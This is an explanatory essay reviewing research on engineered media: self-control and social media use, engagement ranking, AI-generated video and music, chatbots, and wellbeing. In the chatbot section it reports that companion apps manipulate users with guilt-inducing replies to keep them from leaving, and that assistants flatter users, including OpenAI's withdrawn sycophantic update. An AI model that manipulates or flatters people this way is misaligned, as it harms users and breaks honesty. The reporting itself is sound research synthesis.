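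The economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, they offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Since being paid to use the apps less weakened the habit, using them more presumably strengthens it.

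To test for self-control problems, the economists let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted. When someone reached a limit, the app closed. Some people could then extend the limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. The delay was meant to reduce temptation, because a person who must wait is deciding about later use.

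Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of the group set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and the reduction shrank only slightly over 12 weeks, so novelty probably doesn't explain it. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Someone who expected to stop at the right time anyway would have no reason to pay for them.

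People were partly aware of their own weaknesses. They correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. But those who knew about the bonus three weeks ahead barely cut back beforehand, although doing so would have made the later reduction easier. People who received neither treatment repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps by about 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use. An error this small suggests that most people who open a feed have a fair idea of how long they will stay.

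Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22-minute reduction that the limits produced because it comes from a model of long-run behaviour, in which overuse now strengthens the habit later. The model depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how people respond to incentives, so the 22-minute figure is more reliable. However, the surveys led people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and a setting buried in a menu would probably have reduced use by less.

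People also differ widely from the average. In Allcott and colleagues' later brief, self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the study, about 42% did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. If media take up hours of a minority's time and leave other people much as they were, they would not make everyone passive.

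The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, studied in the first months of the pandemic. Weighting the results to match the American population makes the estimated self-control problem larger. Short-video feeds have since spread across the platforms, which could have raised the share of use that people regret. On the 2020 figures, though, about two-thirds of use would remain if people had perfect self-control, so most of the time they spent on these apps was time they would have chosen to spend there the day before.

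### Ranking by what people say they want

If people's reflective wishes differ from what they click on, a feed ranked by those wishes should look different from one ranked by clicks. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

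Users rated the tweets picked by the engagement ranking slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. The engagement ranking's tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. But users rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list, and found much more anger in them. The ranking also favoured tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side.

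Milli and colleagues conclude that the engagement ranking does not cater to stated preferences, which fits their political results better than their overall ones. Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the tiny overall improvement in ratings suggests that some of the extra time went on things people did not particularly want. But the engagement ranking may have served a person who follows football, cooking and friends about as well as the chronological list, or slightly better. The overall result matters more than the political one for concerns about entertainment.

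The researchers also built a third list from the tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement ranking. It also left out many tweets from the user's political opponents and reduced hostility towards the user's own side, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Even when asked what they want to see, people apparently still like to see their opponents attacked. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them, so a list drawn from the whole platform might have been better.

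*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. They first spent a minute scrolling through eight news posts and reacting as they normally would, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources, but their reactions had shown no such preference.

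In an interview afterwards, each participant chose an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by how many reactions they had originally received. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Random order ignores popularity, so the participants must have tended to rank the posts with the most reactions lower.

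The result is striking, but the evidence is weak. The researchers left out four people who showed no gap between their coins and their reactions. The test for a gap was also easy to meet. It required only a reaction to a low-quality post of a kind to which the person had given one coin or none, and anyone who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would have given most of them one. The participants were choosing for somebody else in front of an interviewer, which probably made them more high-minded than they would be alone. The engagement feed reflected what a crowd had liked, whereas a real feed adapts to one person. The study shows that young people can describe and build a feed they think is better, but it doesn't show that they would use it.

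### The case for personalised feeds

Personalisation helps people find things they like among millions of choices. To measure how much its recommendations had improved, Netflix ran an experiment covering 8.5 million people in early 2025. For 60 days, it kept some subscribers on an old version of the system while others received every update. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the updates led people to watch more and to rely more on the recommendations. Viewing moved away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, which suggests that the system had become better at matching programmes to individual tastes.

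The paper's authors all worked at Netflix, and they treat an increase in viewing as a sign that people are better served, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues question. A separate field experiment by Donnelly and others, which Uğurel and Yabe (2026) summarise in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, put a monetary value on the benefit to consumers. Personalised rankings left them substantially better off than a single list of bestsellers, although some gained much more than others.

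People can overuse a product and still get a great deal of value from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. On these figures, overuse cancels only part of the benefit. However, a platform may be valuable to someone partly because their friends are on it. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Bursztyn and others (2025), who found that social media's benefits turned negative once they counted the harm to people who stay off it. Some users would rather the platform did not exist, but stay because leaving alone would cut them off. Time limits don't solve that problem, because it isn't caused by a lack of self-control.

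Stated preferences can also mislead. People tell a survey that they want documentaries and then watch crime shows, which may better reflect what they want after a tiring day. They give up nothing by answering a survey, and their answers can describe the person they would like to be. If a service recommended only what its subscribers claimed to want and many of them cancelled, it would be hard to argue that this had served them better. This objection is weaker against the time limits in the 2020 experiment, because people who set them gave up something they could otherwise have had.

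Companies also have a commercial reason to limit how moreish their feeds are. People who come to regret their evenings may leave for good, and in the model a feed that becomes too moreish loses its audience. But the threat of leaving protects people only from sessions that are worse for them than not using the feed at all. A company can take nearly all the value out of someone's evening and still keep them as a user, as the last row of the table shows. Habit weakens the protection further, since people may return to a feed even if they didn't enjoy it.

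A longer session can therefore have two causes. Some features make a feed better, so that people planning their week would allow themselves more time for it, while others make it harder to stop, so that the same people would allow themselves less. Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by adding or removing one feature at a time, such as autoplay, and recording how people change the limits they set for the following day.

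## Does AI-generated content hold people more strongly than what came before?

A feed that ranks posts can choose only from what already exists. If nobody has filmed the video that would hold a particular viewer best, the feed shows the nearest substitute. A generative model could make that video, measure how long the person watches, and adjust the next one. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined something similar, a game that adapts its plot and sounds to each player. Companies have now released enough generated video, music and conversation to compare this idea with how people have behaved.

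### What generation adds to ranking

A larger supply of videos adds less by itself than one might expect. If the appeal of videos to one viewer follows a bell curve, the best of a million random videos would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion about 6.1. A thousand times as many videos would put the best one only about a quarter further above the average, and the platform would still have to find it. AI generation would matter more if a model learned what a viewer responds to and made videos that suited them better on average than the ones people upload. The gain would probably be largest for viewers with unusual tastes, because few people make videos for them.

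To generate content that holds attention, a company needs a feedback loop. One model learns from past behaviour to predict how well an item will hold attention, a generator makes new items that the model scores highly, and people's reactions to them become data for the next round. Advertisers have gone furthest in building this loop. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained one model to predict how well an ad would perform, then trained a text generator to write ads that the first model scored highly. In a live test, people clicked on these ads 6.7% more often than on ads from a generator trained only to imitate good ones.

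A generator that optimizes for a model's predictions will also find items that the model overrates, so it is important to test its output live. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) trains a model on past experiments in which one ad or email beat another with the same audience. The model guides a generator to a short list of new versions, which are then tested in a new experiment on real people to find the winner.

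Personalisation is much coarser than one version per person. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) reports that Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, tested ad titles written for different kinds of user. The system sorted users into 256 groups and wrote the titles in advance, because language models were too slow to write one for each person on the spot. Douyin's advertising measures improved by 0.3% to 0.5%, which the developers consider a good gain for a system that was already heavily tuned. Models have become faster since, but generating a video takes far more computation than writing a title.

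The closest thing to a trial of watch time also involved titles. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform in which AI-written titles increased the time people spent watching by 0.9%. The titles were often worse than human ones, but they helped the system match videos to viewers. This small gain therefore came from better selection among videos made by people.

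Video made for one viewer and revised as they watch is still hypothetical. One obstacle is that a single viewer supplies little data. An advertiser can compare two versions of an ad using thousands of people's clicks, but someone who watches 200 short videos in an evening supplies only 200 reactions, many of which depend on mood or tiredness. A personal video generator would have to rely mostly on other viewers' data, as ranking systems already do.

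### Vibes and Sora

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed in which AI generated every video. Meta added Vibes to its Meta AI app on 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta AI's mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users*, and OpenAI released its Sora app five days later. Sora let people put themselves and their friends into short videos. It reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT had, even though people needed an iPhone and an invitation.

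Few people who tried Sora kept using it. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that fewer than 8% of users were still there after 30 days, compared with more than 30% for the top consumer apps. Sensor Tower also found that people spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora and 90 on TikTok, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI hopes the Disney deal boosts Sora*. In December, when Sora was available on both iPhone and Android, people downloaded it about 3.2 million times and TikTok more than 18 million times, as Broderick and Bumas report in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*.

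Vibes did a little better, with help from Meta's size. It had about 2 million daily users in November 2025, when Sora had about 673,000. But Rani Molla of Sherwood News points out that Threads, which Meta also promotes through Facebook and Instagram, had 150 million. Social Media Today reports that about 702,000 of the Vibes users were in India and only 23,000 in Europe, where the feed had just launched. It also reports that use had fallen slightly over the week, while Briefly's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed*, which summarises the same leaked figures, reports 1% growth. Either way, rapid growth had stopped within seven weeks. Vibes has since gained its own app.

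Sora was an imperfect test of engagement optimisation. In *The Sora feed philosophy*, published on 3 February 2026, OpenAI said that the ranking would favour "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling". It would put posts from people's connections ahead of posts from strangers, and users could tell the feed in words what they were in the mood for. The system still used views, likes and comments, and OpenAI did not publish their weights. If OpenAI followed this policy, it deliberately gave up some watch time, which can explain part of the gap with TikTok. But an exceptionally compelling feed should still have kept more than one user in twelve.

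OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora, and the app shut down on 26 April. The company said it wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A deal for Disney to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI ended before any money changed hands. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that users had fallen from about a million to 500,000. Some at OpenAI also worried that low-quality, attention-seeking videos would damage its brand, and competition from Anthropic made coding and business products a better use of its chips. A company short of chips might close even a popular app, so the retention figures are better evidence of weak demand than the closure is.

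Sora's costs are also evidence against the idea that a company can generate endless entertainment for almost nothing. A million dollars a day for 500,000 to a million users comes to $1 to $2 per user per day, or roughly $365 to $730 a year. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that Meta's older apps, such as Facebook and Instagram, earn an average of several hundred dollars a year from each American who also uses Muse, Meta's AI personal agent (Meta, 2026). A company can spread the cost of one video over a million viewers, but it has to recover the cost of a video made for one person from that person's attention alone. This obstacle may be temporary, since Meta expects to cut the cost of running Muse more than tenfold within a year.

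Some of Sora's early appeal was social. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* quotes the writer M.G. Siegler, who was drawn in by jokes and by videos of friends. Accounts that reposted Sora clips on Instagram and YouTube got millions of views in the first week or two, but in the first half of December only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag got a million views or more. According to Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026), people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, where they already had accounts. OpenAI had to persuade people both to watch generated video and to join a new social network, and most new social networks fail.

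### Generated videos in ordinary feeds

On TikTok and YouTube, AI-generated videos compete with filmed ones for the same viewers. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025 and more than three billion by July 2026 (Khusoko, 2026). *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, from Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, contains the most widely reported count of how many such videos people see. In May 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos it received (59%) as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI content made to collect views or sway opinion. When it did the same on YouTube Shorts, it classed 104 of 500 (21%) as slop.

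The TikTok figure comes from one account in one place, and someone at Kapwing had to judge which videos were careless. It also describes only what TikTok shows a new user. Kapwing didn't record whether real users watched those videos or scrolled past them, or what an account receives after a month of use. As TikTok adjusts the feed to a viewer's tastes, the share of generated videos should rise if they hold people better and fall if people find them dull.

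Generated videos can make up a high share of successful videos even if each is less appealing than a filmed one. If people upload ten generated videos for every filmed one, and each generated video is a fifth as likely to catch on, two-thirds of the successful videos will still be generated.

Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos on popular hashtag pages and found that the share varied widely by subject. It was 57.4% for children's videos and 35% for science and education, but less than 2% for fitness, music and fashion. Under the tag #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop. Generated video seems to do best where viewers don't need to see a real person, and perhaps where they are too young to be selective. The figure for children's videos is the most worrying for the argument about learning, because children's tastes are still forming.

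Some AI-generated videos do find an audience. In January 2026 YouTube removed 16 channels for inauthentic content, with a combined 35 million subscribers and nearly five billion views, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Four of the top ten channels in Broderick and Bumas's YouTube subscriber ranking for summer 2025 posted only AI-generated videos. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 results of TikTok searches in Spain, Germany and Poland, and found that people shared posts with synthetic images about 1.15 times as often as other posts. This modest advantage may reflect the topics that people use AI to illustrate, or videos so odd that viewers send them to friends. Shares are also a poor measure of how long people watched.

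### Music that few people play

Deezer, a French music streaming service, detects and labels AI-generated tracks, so its listening figures are unusually clear. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically bots playing tracks to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, human listening to AI music could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

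The supply of AI music has grown without a matching rise in listening. AI tracks made up 34% of daily uploads in November 2025 (Deezer, 2025) and about 44% the following April. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports no sustained increase in streams to match.

Comparing uploads with streams still exaggerates how little people want this music. The upload figure covers only one day's new tracks, while streams are spread over the whole catalogue, and a new song by an unknown band also gets few plays. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people hear them mainly by searching or following a link. In *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), Deezer credits its own measures for the low listening. The fraud also distorts the upload figure. If most uploaders want royalties from bots, the number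 of uploads reflects the money they hope to collect and has little to do with demand from listeners.

Experiments that play people both AI-generated and human music avoid these problems. In Deezer's survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, 97% could not tell which of three songs were AI-generated and which was human. Someone guessing separately about each song would get all three right one time in eight, so a 3% success rate suggests these songs misled people. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), a more careful study, listeners did no better than chance when the two songs in a pair were chosen at random, but could pick out the AI song when the two were very similar.

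People can fail to notice a difference between AI and human work without preferring the AI version. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 60.5% of participants preferred the AI piece when the music was calm and 42.1% when it was upbeat. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Of the 34 participants who preferred the calm AI piece, 32 thought a person had composed it. People may like music more when they believe a person wrote it, or they may assume that a person wrote whatever they like. The sample was small, and the study didn't measure how long people would keep listening.

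People seem to react differently to learning that content is AI-made. In Deezer's survey, 66% of streaming users said they would try fully AI-generated music at least once, 40% said they would skip it, and 45% wanted a way to filter it out. People may mind less when they want information. *PaperTok* (2026) tested AI-made videos about research papers and found that they scored higher for engagement and entertainment than two other types of video. Of 100 audience members, 55 said that learning about the use of AI did not affect their opinion, and 36 said it reduced their trust.

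### Chatbots that adapt to the user

A chatbot comes closer to the full loop than any video feed, because it writes every reply for one person and that person's answer shapes the next. People also seem to keep using chatbots. Zuckerberg reported that engagement per person with the Meta AI chatbot more than doubled between April and October 2026, as Meta introduced new models. About 25% of people who have set up a Muse agent use it on any given day. But Muse's most common use is shopping, so people who return to it daily may simply be getting things done.

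In the best-known trial of how such use affects people, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cathy Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may just have talked to it more, and no group went without a chatbot. In the randomized comparison, people assigned personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent.

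The researchers asked participants to use a general assistant for at least five minutes a day, and average use was only slightly higher. Such an assistant evidently does not hold most people who are asked to try it, though a small group of heavy users could still have problems.

Companion apps, which offer a character to befriend or date, may have a stronger pull. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a generated product outperformed an older one, and the difference benefited the user, at least in the short term.

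De Freitas and colleagues also studied what happens when people try to leave. In a 2025 audit of six popular companion apps, the apps answered more than a third of users' farewells with replies designed to delay them, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret. In experiments, such replies increased activity in the chat after a goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low starting point, since most people stop after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect, which makes it a small, clear case of wanting without liking.

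Chatbots can also become more attractive by flattering people. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found flattery in five leading AI assistants. Human raters and the models trained to predict their ratings sometimes scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one.

OpenAI provided a large-scale example in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in an early test had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't isolate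 the effect of the ratings, but it fits what Sharma and colleagues found.

People give a thumbs-up deliberately, unlike a pause while scrolling, but they can sincerely approve of an answer that does them no good. In experiments with 1,604 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had some participants talk to a flattering model about a quarrel. These people became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated the model's answers as better and said they were more willing to use it again. The researchers did not track whether they actually used it again.

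### Supply, demand and a fair test

The supply of AI-generated content clearly exceeds demand in music and in feeds made only of AI video. This is less clear on TikTok and YouTube, where some generated videos draw very large audiences, but there is no evidence yet that generated videos hold viewers longer than good filmed ones. The best evidence of a stronger pull is for companion chatbots, which only some people want. These findings come from products that mostly imitate existing songs, clips and conversations, so they are a poor guide to a video generator trained directly on watch time, which could have a much stronger pull.

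Such a product would be easy to recognise in the right data. More than 30% of its users would still be using it after a month, as with the top apps today, and their daily time on it would stay high after the novelty wore off. It would hold each person more strongly as it learned about them. Most importantly for the argument about passive lives, people would take the extra time from friends, sport, study or sleep, instead of just switching from television and other feeds.

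A platform could test this by removing generated videos from the feeds of a random group for several months and removing the same number of equally popular filmed videos from the feeds of another. If generated videos hold people more strongly, the first group's viewing should fall further. The platform could also let both groups set time limits for the following day, as Allcott and colleagues did, to find out whether generated videos are more worthwhile or just harder to stop watching. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from their search results. That will show how many people want to avoid it, but not how it affects their listening, because most people who hide it will never have played it.

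## Does heavy use of engineered media leave people worse off or less able?

Time spent on engineered media is a loss only if people end up less happy or less capable than they would otherwise have been. Nearly all the research is about social media, and much of it is about young people. The widest recent collection is *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), which draws mainly on the Gallup World Poll. Gallup asks people in more than 140 countries to rate their lives from 0 to 10.

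### Young people's happiness around the world

In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, people under 25 rated their lives at 7.5 on average between 2006 and 2011, and 0.8 points lower between 2020 and 2025. The Wellbeing Research Centre's press release *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a fall of almost one point, which is accurate for the United States and Canada (0.98) but not for Australia and New Zealand (0.65). Young people's ratings also fell by 0.39 in Britain and Ireland and by 0.30 in the rest of Western Europe. Elsewhere they mostly rose, including by about a quarter of a point in Latin America.

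By 2022, at least 90% of under-25s in each of these regions had used social media in the previous month, so its spread alone cannot explain why young Americans became unhappier and young Latin Americans happier. Helliwell and colleagues estimate that differences in hours of use account for only 8% of the gap between the American decline and the smaller British and Irish decline among girls, and 5% among boys. The language of the content may matter, since young people's ratings fell less in French-speaking Quebec than in the rest of Canada. But young people in Britain and Ireland can watch the same English-language videos as young Americans, and their ratings fell less than half as far.

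More detailed evidence comes from PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, which in 2022 asked pupils in 47 countries about their life satisfaction and time online. Satisfaction was highest among those who used social media for less than an hour a day. Girls in Western Europe who used it for more than seven hours scored almost a full point lower than girls there who used it for less than an hour. The gap was about half as large among girls elsewhere, almost half a point among boys in Western Europe, and close to zero among boys in the other countries. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not ask about life satisfaction, so the data leave out four of the countries where young people's happiness fell furthest.

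Light users were also happier on average than pupils who used no social media. A little social media may be good for them, but 15-year-olds who use none are unusual. Only about 6% of girls and 9% of boys used none on weekdays, and some of them had no internet access at all. Non-users were more likely than light users to be very dissatisfied, but also more likely to be completely satisfied. Some had probably been left out by their classmates, while others had plenty to do without a phone.

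What people do online seems to matter as much as how long they spend online. Among the PISA pupils, satisfaction fell faster with hours of social media, gaming and browsing for fun than with hours of communication, news, learning or making content. In a 2021 survey of about 31,000 Mexicans, people who often used WhatsApp and Facebook were more satisfied with their lives, while people who often used Instagram, TikTok and X reported more negative emotions and more mental health problems. In a survey of 17 Latin American countries, platforms built around algorithmic content had less favourable results than those built around contacts, though their results were still not bad on average.

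These are all associations, and Helliwell and colleagues make no causal claims for the PISA results. A lonely teenager may turn to TikTok because she is lonely. A boy with a chaotic home may sleep badly, do badly at school and spend his nights online, without any of these causing the others. Moving from low to high belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction about six times as large as moving from high to low social media use, and four times as large among British and Irish girls. But happy pupils find it easier to feel that they belong, so that comparison doesn't establish cause and effect either.

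### Paying people to leave

Researchers can separate cause from effect by choosing at random who leaves a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then paid a randomly chosen group of those who would accept less than $102 to do it in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

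Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day. People reported spending more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The economists equate this to 25–40% of the benefit of treatments such as self-help therapy. About 80% of the group agreed that the break had been good for them, and several weeks later they were using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

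However, people who left Facebook followed the news less and answered fewer factual questions about it correctly. Although they felt better without Facebook, they still wanted a good deal of money to stay away for another month. Four weeks off lowered the amount they asked for by at most 14%. Either they valued something that questions about mood don't measure, such as keeping up with friends, or they had not learned from their own experience.

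*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. They then asked everyone how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

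People who had left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on mood, and people who had left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The average effect is equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is a little over a third of the difference in mood between Americans earning $50,000 to $100,000 and those earning less. The Facebook effect is also about 22% of the benefit of an average psychological treatment, and the Instagram effect is about 15%. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

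The second experiment may have found smaller effects because participants mostly replaced one app with another. Among participants whose phones were tracked, those who left Instagram used it 20 minutes less a day but did not spend less time on their phones overall. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, and about three-quarters of that time went to other apps. Someone who replaces Instagram with TikTok is still using engineered media. The results are therefore better evidence about whether Facebook and Instagram are worse than the alternatives on a phone than about whether people would be better off without any of them.

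*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that some groups gained more than others. Among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, emotional state improved by 0.11 standard deviations, which fits the common worry about the app's effect on young women. For Facebook, the gain came mainly from people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the differences could be partly luck, but they remain in the journal version published this November. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and the sample excludes those who would never consider leaving for $150.

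Telling people to cut down on social media has much less effect than paying them to leave it. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which researchers asked some of them to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The instruction did not improve their mental health, but the vast majority of those who received it went over their limit, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of using social media less. However, the Rollins School of Public Health's *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Mental Health in Young Adults, Research Finds* describes a study in which using it less did seem to help.

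A first experiment of this kind on AI assistants also found a small benefit from stopping. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Most had used it for practical tasks, not for company, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help. The effect on loneliness was only just statistically significant during the break. If the effect holds up, it would mean that AI assistants can reduce people's contact with each other without entertaining them, by answering questions they would otherwise have taken to a colleague.

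### Why people use platforms they wish did not exist

A person who leaves a platform alone still lives among people who use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much this matters among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked the students to put a price on three situations, with real money at stake:

1. To leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, users wanted $55 on average. For Instagram they wanted $47.
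2. To leave when the other participants at their university were also being paid to go, they wanted $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram.
3. To have all the participants at their university leave, themselves included, they wanted nothing. They would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram.

The same average user would therefore refuse $50 to give up TikTok alone but pay $24 for everyone to give it up together. These choices are consistent because the two prices compare life on TikTok with different alternatives. Suppose a student has these prices, and her wellbeing is $0 when nobody on campus uses TikTok. She would pay $24 to reach that situation, so her present wellbeing, with everyone using it, is −$24. She would need $55 to become the only person without it, so being in that position is $55 worse, at −$79.

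The study's numbers describe only the end of the process, when everyone has joined. To see how she got there, suppose that using TikTok before anyone else did would have cost her $40 in wasted time, and that both values changed steadily as others joined:

| Other students on TikTok | If she stays off | If she joins | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$40 | Stay off |
| A quarter | −$20 | −$36 | Stay off |
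| Half | −$40 | −$32 | Join |
| All | −$79 | −$24 | Join |

Students who enjoy TikTok for its own sake join first, and each one who joins makes staying off a little lonelier. Once about 42% have joined, a reluctant student is better off joining too. She ends up $24 worse off than when she started, even though she made the best choice available at every step. Her joining also pushes the next reluctant student towards joining.

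*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out is the most common main reason people stay on a platform they wish were gone. It was the main reason for 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users who felt this way. The students in the study might have wished the platforms gone because they disliked technology companies in general, or disliked other people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which nobody uses to keep up with friends. Students wanted to keep those, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

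There is reason for some caution about the exact prices. The researchers said they would carry out the mass departure only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants thought this had about a 45% chance of happening for Instagram. Only around half of those who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The payments suggested that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users wanted to be rid of the platform, but when the researchers simply asked who would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. College students also live unusually close together, so a 50-year-old in a suburb may have much less to miss.

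Even so, the trap changes how to read the experiments that paid individuals to leave Facebook. Their friends stayed on it, so they lost contact and invitations as well as the feed. They might have gained more if everyone had left together. The trap also depends on other people using the same media. A student who doesn't watch TikTok misses the jokes that everyone makes the next day, but wouldn't miss anything by skipping a video that an AI model made for someone else. If entertainment becomes more personal, this reason for using it should weaken, and continued use would depend more on habit and enjoyment.

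### Attention, grades and wages

People could enjoy engineered media and still lose the ability to concentrate or the patience to study. In the PISA data, pupils' test scores were highest at moderate levels of social media use and sharply lower among the heaviest users. Pupils without internet access scored lowest of all, but they are presumably also the poorest, so the comparison may partly reflect other differences between families.

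Short videos might be expected to harm attention, because they change every few seconds and never require the viewer to stay with one thing. In *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, Lan Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pooled 71 studies of nearly 100,000 people. People who used short-video apps more tended to have poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one) and poorer impulse control (−0.41). The link with poorer mental health was weaker (−0.21). The results were similar for young people and adults.

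These correlations are large for research on media, but they are weak evidence of which came first. Someone who finds it hard to concentrate will find a 20-second video easier to watch than a film. Many researchers in this area also measure "problematic" use by asking whether people have tried to stop and failed. A person with poor impulse control will naturally say yes, so measures of problematic use and impulse control partly overlap. Park (2026), in *The Dark Side of AI-Driven Short-Form Personalized Recommendations*, found that among South Korean university students, the feedback recommendation systems collect was associated with deeper immersion and stronger habits, which were in turn associated with problematic use.

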